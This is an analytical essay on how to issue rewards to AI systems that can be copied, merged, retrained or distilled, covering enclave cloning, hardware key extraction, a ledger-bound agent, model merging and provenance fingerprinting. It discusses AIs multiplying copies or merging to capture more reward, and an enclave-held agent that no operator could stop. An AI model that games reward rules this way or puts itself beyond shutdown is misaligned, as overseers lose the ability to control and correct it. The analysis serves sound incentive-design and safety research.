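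This could strongly deter an AI from lending to a stranger. Suppose all its credentials together are worth 500 to it, and there is a 30% chance that a borrower would take everything. Lending one credential then carries an expected loss of 150, while the buyer in the earlier example would pay at most 18 for a month's hours.

The deterrent is much weaker if the borrower is the AI's own copy. If the AI gives a copy's gains a weight of w relative to its own, the expected cost falls to

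0.3 × 500 × (1 − w),

which is 15 at w = 0.9 and zero at w = 1. The AI may not even need to lend anything, because a copy of its full stored state already contains the secrets. The penalty then has no act of sharing to deter.

Linking the credential to something valuable outside the system does not help much either. In earlier work on pseudonyms, Lysyanskaya and others regarded people with "nothing to lose in the outside world" as invalid users, and most AIs today would fit that description. Humans could give an AI something to lose, such as a key that lets whoever has it delete the AI's stored weights. Sharing the credential would then also share the key, which a stranger could use for blackmail. But an exact copy came from the same weights, so if the AI wants to keep them, the copy probably does too.

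*Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation* (Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest, 1998) describes a scheme for a person who wants to use their access rights from a laptop while travelling. The traveller can safely delegate rights to a temporary key on the laptop, but not to another person. The difference is clear for a human, but an AI that delegates to its copy could be delegating to itself or to someone else, depending on whether the two share goals.

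The once-only credential may have some effect on copies that can't communicate, because if two of them present it without knowing about each other, they expose everything that both of them hold. Copies that can leave each other a note saying "already used" avoid this.

### Keys inside a protected chip

Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment, runs programs in protected areas called enclaves, which the operating system can start and stop but not read.

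*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023) explains the two functions that an issuer of AI rewards would need. Remote attestation produces a signed statement that a particular program is running in an enclave on a genuine chip. The statement includes a short fingerprint of the program's code, so the issuer can identify the program before sending it a secret. Sealing lets the enclave save data to disk, encrypted with a key that depends on both the chip and the program, so another machine cannot decrypt it.

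Suppose the issuer sends an AI's enclave a signing key and a balance of 10 hours. The enclave spends all 10, saves a file with a balance of zero, and shuts down. Whoever controls the operating system could restart it with the older file, which has a balance of 10. This is called a rollback attack. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in the hardware that can only go up. The enclave saves the counter's value with the balance, and at the next start it rejects the file as out of date if the hardware counter is higher than the saved value.

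A counter does not necessarily prevent cloning. An attacker can start two enclaves from the latest file before either has spent anything. Both find the correct counter value and a balance of 10, so each can spend 10 hours before it next has to save. SGX does not limit how many enclaves can run the same program on one chip, and attestation cannot tell them apart because they have the same fingerprint. If one receives a secret and seals it, all the others can open the sealed file.

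Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found that 14, about 20%, were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used counters and were safe from rollback. The team also carried out a cloning attack on BI-SGX, another of the 14, after adding the counters that other researchers had recommended to prevent rollback.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the 14 databases among the same applications were vulnerable, because an attacker could show two users different versions of the same data. The applications came from curated lists and included many research projects, so the 20% figure may not apply to commercial products. SGX's hardware counters are unavailable in the cloud, where many AI systems run.

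One application, Proof of Luck, prevents cloning by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for a clone or any other program. Eleven applications rely on an outside party to track their state, and nine of those use a shared ledger.

Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster, which detects clones without an outside party. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same chip share. Each enclave fills certain parts of the cache with its own data and measures how long the data takes to read back. A clone uses the same parts and pushes the data out, which makes reading slower. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms, and it slowed the application by at most 4%.

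For an AI reward, CloneBuster could show that only one enclave on a machine was using the key. But if the enclave holds only the key and the model runs outside it, several copies of the model can send requests to the same enclave. To prevent this, the issuer would have to run the whole model inside protected hardware, including all the graphics processors that a large model needs.

Locking a key to one chip also means the holder loses the key if the chip fails, so an operator could get a second working key by falsely reporting a failure.

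### Breaking the hardware

These protections work only if attackers can't extract the chip's secrets. Three attacks published in autumn 2025, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used a small circuit board inserted between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can certify that a program is running in an enclave when it is running outside one, where anyone with access to the machine can copy it.

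StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors published in January 2026, let someone who controlled the host machine interfere with protected software running on it, without physical access. AMD released a patch, but neither Intel nor AMD promises protection against physical attacks on memory.

How much these attacks matter depends on who owns the machine. If the company that issues the rewards also runs the AI on its own servers, the hardware only has to keep the key from the AI and from dishonest staff. If another company hosts the AI and benefits from its rewards, that company's engineers can open the server and insert a circuit board.

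Stefan Dziembowski, Sebastian Faust and Tomasz Lizurej introduced individual cryptography in 2023. It tries to avoid the need for trusted hardware, and its purpose is similar to that of a proof of complete knowledge, which exposes keys locked inside programs that rent them out. IDEAS NCBR (2023), the Polish research centre where two of the three researchers worked, explains that a group can also split a secret so that its members can jointly answer questions about it without any of them having all of it. Subscribers could use this to share an account without trusting one another with the password.

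Individual cryptography prevents this by requiring the user to perform a huge number of calculations on the secret within a short time. A machine that has the whole secret can finish in time, but a group with separate pieces is too slow because it has to exchange messages at every stage. An ordinary processor running an enclave is also too slow if the task requires specialised hardware, such as a Bitcoin miner. At present, an honest user would need that hardware too.

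Like a proof of complete knowledge, the test shows only that at least one machine has the whole secret. Two copies of an AI that trust each other can each hold the secret and pass the test separately.

### Deriving a network from its key

A shared ledger can prevent double use without preventing duplication. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, also uses the ledger to link an agent's key to the neural network it runs. In most systems, an operator can put a different model behind the same account without anyone noticing. Suzuki built an agent for which the ledger would reject that change.

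The construction starts with a private key sk and generates the network's weights W from it:

W = HKDF(sk, tag).

HKDF is a standard function that stretches a short secret into a longer string of random-looking numbers, and the tag is a fixed label. The same key always produces the same weights, but someone who obtains the weights can't recover the key from them.

The network is tiny. At each step t it takes five input numbers xₜ, updates a hidden state hₜ of 16 numbers, and produces five output numbers yₜ:

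hₜ = clamp(A·xₜ + B·hₜ₋₁), yₜ = C·hₜ,

where "clamp" limits each number to between −1 and 1. The tables of weights A, B and C contain 80, 256 and 80 numbers, which makes 416 in total. Suzuki never trained them, so the network has no useful skill.

To register the agent, its owner publishes the public key and a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The owner also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the public key and the weights both come from the same private key. This kind of proof lets others verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs.

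At every later step, the agent's computer proves that it used weights with the registered hash, started from the last state recorded on the ledger, and calculated the new state correctly. It also signs the new state with the private key. A program on the ledger checks the proof and the signature, then replaces the old state's hash with the new one. The ledger stores only these hashes, so the hidden state remains private.

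Suzuki ran one agent on a test network of the Solana blockchain for 2.36 days. The agent completed 166 steps, about one every 20 minutes, and the ledger rejected none. The software on the agent's computer restarted twice and resumed from the recorded state each time. In a separate timing test, each proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics card.

In the substitution test, Suzuki replaced the weights but kept the same key and account. The hash no longer matched, so the ledger rejected the step. The signature already stops outsiders who lack the key, so the weight check mainly serves to stop an operator who has the key from running another network under the agent's name.

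Suzuki scripted these attacks, so they show that the program rejects the attacks its designer thought of. Nobody else has reported trying to break it. Suzuki also accepts two risks. Someone who steals the private key gains all of the agent's authority, and the identity cannot then be moved to a new key. The key is also stored unencrypted on an ordinary computer, where malware or a side channel, such as variations in timing, could reveal it.

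### One history and many running copies

Suzuki also tested two requests to continue from the same recorded state. The ledger accepted the first and rejected the second because the state had already changed. The agent can therefore have only one accepted history on that ledger once the network has finalised each step.

That does not limit the number of running copies, because anyone with the key can regenerate the weights and run the network on another computer without recording it on the ledger. The copies' behaviour would not reveal them either. In one comparison, two networks with the same key and inputs remained identical at every step, while a pair with different keys soon diverged.

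If the issuer gives 10 hours a month to whoever adds the next accepted step, an AI and its 13 copies get only 10 hours a month in total, because they all extend the same history. Giving the hours to the first copy that claims them would have much the same effect without requiring proofs.

A copy could also register the same key with another program or ledger and start a second history there. Suzuki notes that these duplicates are easy to recognise because they share a public key. An issuer could accept only one ledger, or check the others for the same key before granting a reward. A copy with a new key would also have different weights, so it would not be running the original network.

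The ledger does not prevent a handover either. A seller can give a buyer the private key, or rent it out through key encumbrance, and the buyer can then continue the history with the same weights.

Suzuki suggests keeping the key in an enclave or splitting it among several computers so that no operator can copy it. In an experiment Suzuki cites, an agent called tee_hee_he had sole control of its accounts from inside an enclave, and even its developers could not get in while it ran.

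This would strengthen the binding but weaken human control. Suzuki warns that an agent that could also earn money and create descendants might keep running with no single operator able to stop it, and recommends designing a way for people to vote to pause such agents before anyone combines these features. An issuer could still withhold its rewards, but that would matter less to an agent that could support itself with its own income.

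### Could the weights come from training?

A useful AI gets its abilities from training, which changes its weights. After the first update, the weights no longer equal HKDF(sk, tag), so the proof that links them to the key fails.

The simplest fix would be to register a hash of the finished weights. A check against the ledger could still detect whether an operator later replaced the weights. But anyone with a copy of the file could register the same hash under a new key and claim to be a new recipient. Suzuki's construction prevents this because a different key produces a different network.

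Suzuki proposes starting from weights derived from a key, then proving that each update follows from the previous weights, an approved training signal and the key. A copied model could not then register under another key, because its owner could not show a valid path from that key's starting weights to the finished model. Suzuki leaves this construction for future work. An existing extension can replace the weights with new ones derived from the key, but this involves no learning.

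The proof would take a very long time. A network with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has about 10 million times as many as Suzuki's agent. Much of the 39 seconds is fixed overhead, so the proof would not take 10 million times as long. However, Suzuki expects the proving time to grow roughly with the amount of arithmetic once the network is large, and training involves far more arithmetic than running the network once.

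Developers usually train one large model and adapt it for different uses. If the weights of each of the ten AIs had to start from its own key, they would have to train ten large models separately. Developers could instead share one model and derive only a small added set of weights from each key, but then anyone with the shared model could make another added set. Even with complete training proofs, someone could train a new network to imitate an existing AI's answers and register it as an independent AI.

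### Keys in quantum states

A secret can be stored in the quantum state of a particle, such as a photon, so that nobody can duplicate it. Someone without the right information cannot measure the state reliably, and measuring it the wrong way changes it. The no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, shows that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

Stephen Wiesner had already used this idea in a design for banknotes. A bank puts each of n particles in one of four states, chosen at random, and keeps a secret list of the states. The bank can later check the note by using the list to choose how to measure each particle. Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012) proved that the best attempt to turn one such note into two that both pass succeeds with probability (3/4)ⁿ. With 100 particles, that is about 3 in 10 trillion.

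Wiesner's quantum banknotes are designed to be impossible to copy, but they can still change hands because money has to be easy to spend. If humans paid an AI with them, it could therefore sell its reward.

One-shot signatures, which Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed in 2020, are closer to what an issuer needs. A holder creates a quantum signing key and an ordinary public key for checking signatures. The quantum key stops working after it signs one message, so even the person who made it cannot sign two different messages with it.

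A holder could use a series of these keys to build a single history without a ledger. Each message would include the public key for the next signature, so the holder could not sign two competing continuations. Two copies of an AI could not both sign the next step, even if they had the same memories. But they could share the device that contains the quantum key, and a seller could hand over the history by putting a buyer's public key in the next message.

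Researchers found a fatal error in the 2020 security argument, and Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) gave the first construction with a security proof that does not rely on an idealised model. It requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but learn almost nothing about how it works. Issuers could not use one-shot signatures for AI rewards with today's technology. Current versions of the obfuscation are far too slow, and a holder would also need a large, reliable quantum computer and a memory that preserved the key until it was needed.

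Scott Aaronson's proposal for quantum copy-protection (2009) would protect the program as well as its key. The user would receive a quantum state that they could use to run the program but could not turn into two working copies. This cannot protect a program that others can reconstruct from its answers. That is a serious limitation for AI models, since developers already train models to imitate one another. Someone would also have to delete the ordinary file of weights used to make the quantum version.

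### Keys, chips and histories

All-or-nothing credentials and one-shot signatures bind a reward to a key, enclaves bind it to a chip, and Suzuki's ledger binds it to a history and a fixed set of weights. None of these methods binds it to a set of goals. An operator can change an AI's instructions so that it works for a former rival without changing its key, chip or weights, and the ledger will still accept its next step. Two copies with the same goals can also have different keys on different chips, and an issuer that relies on keys or chips will count them as two holders even though they spend their hours on the same goals.

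## How merging and retraining combine or replace recipients

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually without further training. Developers mostly do it to get several skills into one model. Merging also turns several holders of a reward into one, the reverse of what copying does. If each of the original models was receiving 10 hours of human work a month, the issuer has to decide how many hours the merged model should get.

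### How developers merge models

The simplest method is averaging. If W₁ to Wₙ are the weights of n models, the merged weights are

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + aₙWₙ,

where the shares a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. The calculation combines the numbers at each position in the files, so the models need the same architecture. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, trained 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, with different settings. The best single version classified 80.38% of test images correctly, and an equal average of all 72 managed 79.97%. When the researchers added versions one at a time and kept only those that did not lower accuracy on a separate set of images, the average reached 81.03%.

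Task arithmetic, the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), combines the changes that result from fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. If the base model has weights W₀, the change in version i is τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀, and the merged model is

W = W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

The number λ sets how strongly the changes apply. At λ = 1/n, the result is the plain average. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) uses 0.3 because earlier work found that this value suited many combinations of tasks.

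Changes from fine-tuning can conflict when models are merged. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight by 0.0006 in model A and lowered it by 0.0004 in model B. Averaging the two raises the weight by only 0.0001, so the merged model loses most of A's change, which may have been needed, and all of B's.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, dealt with this in three steps. They reset all but the largest changes in each model to zero, typically keeping the top 20%. For each weight, they then added up the remaining changes to see whether the total was positive or negative. Finally, they averaged only the changes with the same sign as the total. If S is the set of models with such a change and τ̂ᵢ is model i's change after the first step, each merged weight is

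W = W₀ + λ · (1/|S|) · Σ τ̂ᵢ, summed over the models in S.

In the example, if the first step keeps both changes, the weight rises by the full 0.0006 at λ = 1 because A's change is larger. TIES beat the best alternative by an average of 2.3 percentage points on language tasks and 1.7 on vision tasks.

DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thins out the changes at random before merging. It replaces each change τᵢ with

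τ̃ᵢ = mτᵢ / (1 − p),

where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. At p = 0.9, nine changes in ten disappear and the rest become ten times as large, so the expected change stays the same. Models often kept their abilities after losing 90% of their changes, and the largest could lose 99%.

Later tests have been less favourable to the more elaborate methods. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models and merged two to twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. Across 16 benchmarks, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because the researchers applied its changes at a tenth of full strength. In preliminary tests for *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*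 (2026), TIES on its own never produced usable output.

Merged models can keep much of what their parents could do. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this happens most consistently when the parents are similar in size and their tasks are related. Each added model helps less, according to the theory in *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025), which covers one common form of fine-tuning.

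### Why a shared ancestor matters

Models fine-tuned from the same base usually merge well because units in the same position still have the same function. In separately trained models, units with the same function may be in different positions, so averaging the models position by position can mix unrelated weights, even if both models give the same answers.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured the damage caused by mixing two models' weights. They moved step by step from one model's weights to the other's and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the mixture predicts text. The barrier is the highest loss along the way minus the average loss of the two models. It was 4.60 for two separately trained Pythia models with a billion weights each, and fell to 0.23 when they first rearranged both models' internal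 layout without changing their answers.

It also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. The method requires models of the same design and dimensions. Even if a merged model predicts text well, that does not prove it has the skills of both original models.

How easily the ten AIs can be merged therefore depends on where they came from. If all ten are fine-tuned versions of one company's model, an operator with the files can merge any six on ordinary processors. None of these methods will work if the AIs come from companies whose models have different designs.

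### Three rules for a merged model's rewards

Suppose an operator merges six of the ten AIs. The issuer could give the merged model the sum of their entitlements, let those entitlements lapse and treat the model as one new recipient, or let it inherit only the entitlement of its largest contributor.

| Rule | Hours for the merged model | Hours for each of the other four | Total hours issued |
|---|---|---|---|
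| Entitlements add up | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Entitlements lapse, fixed ration of 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Entitlements lapse, pool of 100 shared equally | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Largest contributor's entitlement survives, fixed ration of 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Under the additive rule, the merged model has 60 of the 100 hours and can dictate terms to the other four AIs, even though nobody sold anything. If the operator deletes the six original models, none of them can report the merger, whereas if one AI had bought the hours from five others, any of the sellers could report the purchase.

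If the operator keeps the originals, the issuer has to stop their rations when the merged model starts receiving its own. Otherwise, the issuer will owe 60 hours to the merged model, 60 to the originals and 40 to the other four AIs.

The additive rule is also easy to abuse without a real merger. An operator could give model A a share of 95% and models B to F 1% each:

W = W₀ + 0.95τ_A + 0.01(τ_B + τ_C + τ_D + τ_E + τ_F).

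The merged model should behave much like A, but it would inherit all six rations. The issuer could scale each inherited ration by its model's share in the merge, which would give the merged model 10 hours. A merge of six models with equal shares would also get 10 hours, so with this scaling the additive rule would have much the same effect as a lapse rule.

When entitlements lapse, five recipients remain and the merged model has one share. If the issuer divides a fixed pool, the family loses 40 hours by merging and everyone else's ration doubles, so the family has little reason to merge for the sake of rewards. However, any three of the five recipients could now pool 60 hours, which previously took six of the ten.

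The largest contributor to a merged model can be hard to identify. An equal average of six models has none, and a developer could create one by raising a single model's share from 16.7% to 17%. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes task arithmetic as a weighted average that includes the base model, whose share is 1 − nλ when n models each have weight λ. With six models at λ = 0.1, the base model has a 40% share and is the largest contributor, even if humans never promised it anything. At λ = 0.3, its share is −80%, which makes little sense as a claim to a reward.

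### Cancelling a debt by merging

A lapse rule protects the other AIs from cornering but gives the developer a way out of its promises. Suppose a developer owes model A 10 hours of human work a month for the next year. It could merge A with a related model that contributes only 1% of the result, delete A, and say that the recipient no longer exists. The developer would keep nearly all of A's abilities and save 120 hours of work.

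A could foresee this. If it estimates a 30% chance that such a merger will happen before it receives any hours, the promise of 120 hours is worth only 84 hours to it. The developer's motive would also be hard to prove, because merging is ordinary practice. For example, *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a developer's merging techniques, including averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

One solution is to transfer the hours each AI has already earned to the merged model and let their future rations lapse. The developer would then gain nothing by merging an AI after it has done the work. If six AIs had each saved one month's ration, the merged model would receive a one-time transfer of 60 hours, and a limit on saving would reduce that amount.

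The issuer could instead keep the weights of every model it owes a reward to, as Anthropic already does for its public models. It would then owe the reward to the stored original, and the merged model would start with no claim to it. This works for a reward such as continued storage, but an hour of human advice is useful only if the developer runs the original again to receive it.

### Retraining, distillation and successors

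Merging at least happens on a particular day. Fine-tuning can change a recipient a little every week under the same name and account.

A developer can avoid its obligation with a routine update if any change to the weights ends the entitlement. But if the entitlement survives every change, an AI can use fine-tuning to buy rewards. For example, an AI that wants five more rations could pay other operators to retrain their models to pursue its goals, and the issuer's records would still show ten recipients with 10 hours each.

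Distillation trains a new model (the student) to imitate the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The student can have a different architecture and share no weights with the teacher. It may act so much like the teacher that people treat it as the same AI, while the teacher continues to run and collect its own ration. If students can inherit the teacher's reward, the issuer could end up issuing one AI's reward many times. But if they cannot, a developer could replace the teacher with its student and stop providing the reward.

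Replacing a model with a successor raises a similar problem. If rewards end at retirement, an AI that expects to be replaced in six months can earn at most 60 more hours, and by the final month it has only 10 to lose by misbehaving. Letting the successor inherit the rewards would help only if the older AI cares about the successor.

### How much change ends an entitlement

An issuer could limit how far a model's weights may move. A common measure is the cosine between two models' weights, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

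Cosine similarity does not separate important changes from trivial ones. Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine of 0.9998 between Llama-2-7B and Nous-Hermes, a version other developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original. Bin Adil and Aamir's software labelled Nous-Hermes a compressed copy because its weights had changed so little. If an issuer required a cosine of at least 0.999, the fine-tuned model would keep its reward and the compressed copy would lose it, although compression is meant to preserve behaviour.

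A developer could also change the cosine at will. The rearrangements that Li and Shen used before merging change a model's weights but none of its answers, so a developer could shuffle the units inside a model, point to a low cosine, and declare that the recipient was gone. Conversely, Yu and colleagues found that randomly setting 10% of a model's weights to zero could bring its performance close to zero. The cosine would still be about 0.95.

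A test of behaviour avoids these problems. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models f and g the same T prompts and calculate how often their first token, a word or part of a word, is the same:

μ = (1/T) · Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the models agree on prompt xⱼ and 0 if they do not. They reject any fixed cutoff for μ, because the similarity between parent and child varies with the amount of fine-tuning and the task. Their test asks instead whether a model resembles its supposed parent more than it resembles unrelated models. That can establish where the model came from, but it does not say when it has changed too much to keep its reward.

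If an issuer set a cutoff anyway, the result would depend on which version it used for comparison. Suppose each update leaves 95% agreement with the previous version, and the losses compound. Every update would pass an 80% cutoff against its predecessor, however far the model eventually drifted. But if the issuer compared each update with the version that received the promise, agreement would be 81% after four updates and 77% after five. A developer could then make the model fail the cutoff by scheduling the fifth update for the day before a payment.

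Random prompts may also miss the changes that matter most. The models that Hao and Ho trained changed their answers about shutdown but might still complete most ordinary sentences as before. A useful test would therefore include choices that involve the reward. If a model used to accept a tedious task in return for the chance to draw fractals, the issuer could repeat that offer after each update.

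A model's behaviour in such choices is the better basis for setting future rations, because a reward that no longer affects its choices gives it no reason to cooperate. That behaviour is a poor basis for cancelling rewards the model has already earned, because a developer that owed a model fractals could train it to stop wanting them, which might cost less than providing them.

### Finding the parents

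Whichever rule the issuer chooses, the issuer needs to know which models a new model was made from, and developers do not always disclose this. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, have no parent model listed.

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights, internal activity or answers that identifies where the model came from. Tests based on fingerprints work well on models whose makers have not tried to hide their origins:

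| Test | What it examines | Related models found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 of 13 | 0 false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| SELF | Weights | 97.9% | 1% of unrelated pairs matched |
| HuRef-ICS | Weights | 88.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs matched |
| REEF | Internal activity | 62.7% | 1% of unrelated pairs matched |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches wrong |

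The three middle rows come from *SELF* (2025), which compares the methods on 65 models. A method that made no errors in 107 pairs could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. Even at a 1% rate, an issuer that checked each newcomer against ten existing recipients would wrongly match about one unrelated newcomer in ten, if errors were independent, and that newcomer might lose its ration.

Merging makes weight similarity harder to interpret. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares a merged Japanese-language model with its three known parents and finds a weight cosine of at least 0.9989 with each. But Bin Adil and Aamir note that fine-tuned versions of one base typically have cosines above 0.99 with each other, so a sibling that contributed nothing to the merge could score almost as high.

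Bin Adil and Aamir avoid this by subtracting the base model first. If x₀, xᵢ and y are samples of the weights of the base, a possible parent and the merged model, they look for the shares βᵢ that best fit

y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀).

Monarch-7B's maker had published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three parent models. The calculation gave 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The software still did not certify the model as a merger, because two of the parents were very similar and DARE had added random noise.

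The calculation also needs a list of possible parents. When the true parent of a Monarch-7B descendant was missing from the list, the software assigned a 44% share to a grandparent. An issuer could therefore use the method to check a merger that a developer declares, but it would be less reliable for finding a hidden one.

Small shares are especially hard to detect. All three methods compared in *SELF* missed a model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama. An issuer using the additive rule could therefore struggle to confirm that a 1% contributor was in the mixture.

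Developers can also insert fingerprints by training a model to give particular answers to secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes merging a model containing 1,024 such fingerprints with an unmarked one. More than 60% of the fingerprints survived when the marked model had at least half the weight. Each parent in an equal merger of six AIs has only a sixth of the weight, so this result doesn't cover that case.

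These detection rates also assume a cooperative or careless developer. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against people who knew about it and tried to evade it. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that rearranging a model's weights defeats three of their four measures, and that other researchers have broken fingerprints once thought robust.

### What survives distillation

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because a student need not inherit any weights from its teacher. FuseLLM-7B, for example, combines three models through their outputs instead of averaging their weights. *AttnDiff* reports that FuseLLM-7B's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with those of Llama-2-7B, but only 0.02 with OpenLLaMA-7B and zero with MPT-7B. An issuer that checked only weights would find one parent and miss the other two. A measure based on the models' internal attention patterns puts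 the similarity of those two to FuseLLM-7B at about 0.8, but how convincing that is depends on how high unrelated models score.

Methods for detecting distillation often require preparation. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer adds to the teacher's answers and that the student picks up in training. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) improve on this by using a stand-in for the student to choose words that make training on the answers easiest to detect. In their tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, detection was stronger with little loss of quality, even when they did not know the student's architecture.

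An issuer that also runs the teacher could mark the teacher's answers from the day it promises a reward, but this would not help identify a student trained on earlier answers. Even if the issuer could reliably match a student to a teacher, it would still have to decide how much of the teacher's reward the student should inherit, since a developer can train one student on the answers of many teachers.

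## Payment rules when recipients can split and merge

An issuer that cannot tell which AIs are copies, students or mergers of one another could reward contributions instead of recipients. Suppose humans can measure the amount of useful work w submitted under each name, for instance by counting the reported security holes that staff confirm. A payment rule f then gives each name f(w) hours of human help. The issuer does not need to know who is behind a name, provided nobody can earn more by splitting the same work across several names or combining several AIs' work under one.

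Splitting never pays if, for all contributions a and b,

f(a + b) ≥ f(a) + f(b),

and merging never pays if

f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b).

Many natural rules fail one of these tests. The table gives the total pay for the same 100 units of work:

| Rule | One name with 100 | Two names with 50 each | Four names with 25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, f(w) = √w | 10 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Square, f(w) = w² | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
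| Fixed ration of 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Proportional, f(w) = w/10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AI can double its pay under the square-root rule by splitting its work among four names, while two AIs can double their combined pay under the squared rule by merging. A fixed ration rewards splitting even more than the square-root rule does, which is why making 13 copies was so profitable in the earlier example.

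Only a proportional rule passes both tests, as long as more work never earns less pay. Let f(w) be the pay for w units of work. If neither splitting nor merging ever raises total pay, then f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so f(nw) = n·f(w) for any positive whole number n. Let c be the pay for one unit. Since q contributions of size 1/q make one unit, each must earn c/q, so any fraction p/q must earn c·p/q. Any other w, such as √2, lies between two fractions r and s that we can choose as close to w as we like. Because f never decreases, f(w) lies between cr and cs, so f(w) = cw.

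The proof takes the total amount of work as given. If 14 copies do 14 times as much useful work as one, a proportional rule pays them 14 times as much, which they have earned. But the rule overpays if the measure counts the same work more than once, as when all 14 copies report the same security hole. There is also no obvious unit for measuring the absence of sabotage, which may be what humans want most from an AI. Humans could pay for each hour of honest operation, but an AI could then earn more by running idle copies.

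### Dividing a fixed supply

Humans who can work only 100 hours a month cannot promise a fixed rate per unit of the AIs' work. They have to divide a pool of hours, so each AI's reward depends on how much the others contribute. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies this problem for Bitcoin, a digital currency. Computers called miners maintain Bitcoin's ledger and compete to solve a puzzle by guessing. The winner takes a fixed reward, so a miner's expected reward is proportional to its share of the guesses.

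Chen and colleagues looked for every rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule ignores names.
- It hands out the whole reward.
- No miner can gain by dividing its computing power among several accounts.
- No group can merge, share the proceeds according to contribution, and leave every member better off.

If payments are never negative and miners care only about their expected reward, one rule remains. A miner with computing power hᵢ gets the share

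xᵢ = hᵢ / Σⱼ hⱼ.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues split a miner with power h into h miners with power 1. When all miners have power 1, they must get equal shares, because the rule does not depend on their names. If the original miner got more than its proportional share, the small miners would gain by merging. If it got less, it would gain by splitting. They repeat this step until it covers every combination of miners.

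The same reasoning applies to the hours. Suppose AIs A and B each contribute 100 units, and humans divide the 100 hours in proportion to the square roots of the contributions. Each AI gets 50 hours. If A splits its work equally among four names, its total rises to 66.7 hours.

An issuer that may leave some hours unused has only slightly more freedom. If the fourth condition also forbids mergers that help some members and hurt none, the issuer can only multiply everyone's proportional share by the same fraction. The fraction can depend only on the total work done and can't fall as that total rises. Humans could therefore hold back half the hours in a month when the AIs did little, but they couldn't do so because one AI did most of the work. The original fourth condition also allows other rules, including one that pays a miner with more than half the power its usual share and everyone else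 nothing, which would make cornering worse.

### Why lotteries encourage pooling

Bitcoin's rule is proportional, yet most miners join pools that share their winnings. A small miner working alone might wait twenty years on average for its first reward. Chen and colleagues take the popularity of pools as strong evidence that miners dislike risk. They also prove that if recipients dislike risk and a lottery gives the whole reward to one winner, the only rule that ignores names and prevents gains from both splitting and merging is one that never pays anyone.

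This matters because Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse. Suppose its formula is used with α at 0.1 per hour, and humans give all 100 hours to one of the ten AIs at random. Each AI has a 10% chance of a utility close to 1, so its expected utility is about 0.10. If two AIs agree to share, they have a 20% chance of getting 50 hours each, which raises each one's expected utility to about 0.20. If humans instead guarantee each AI 10 hours, each has a utility of 0.63 and no reason to pool for insurance. Chen and colleagues show that when payments are not random, the proportional rule again meets all four conditions, whatever the recipients' attitudes to risk.

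### Dividing too little among too many claims

An issuer that has promised more hours than humans can work is in the same position as a bankrupt firm. In *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, de Frutos (1999) proved that the proportional rule is the only way to divide such a firm's assets so that, in every bankruptcy, no creditor gains by splitting a claim and no group gains by combining claims. The theorem covers rules that pay out all the assets, never charge a creditor, and apply to any finite number of creditors.

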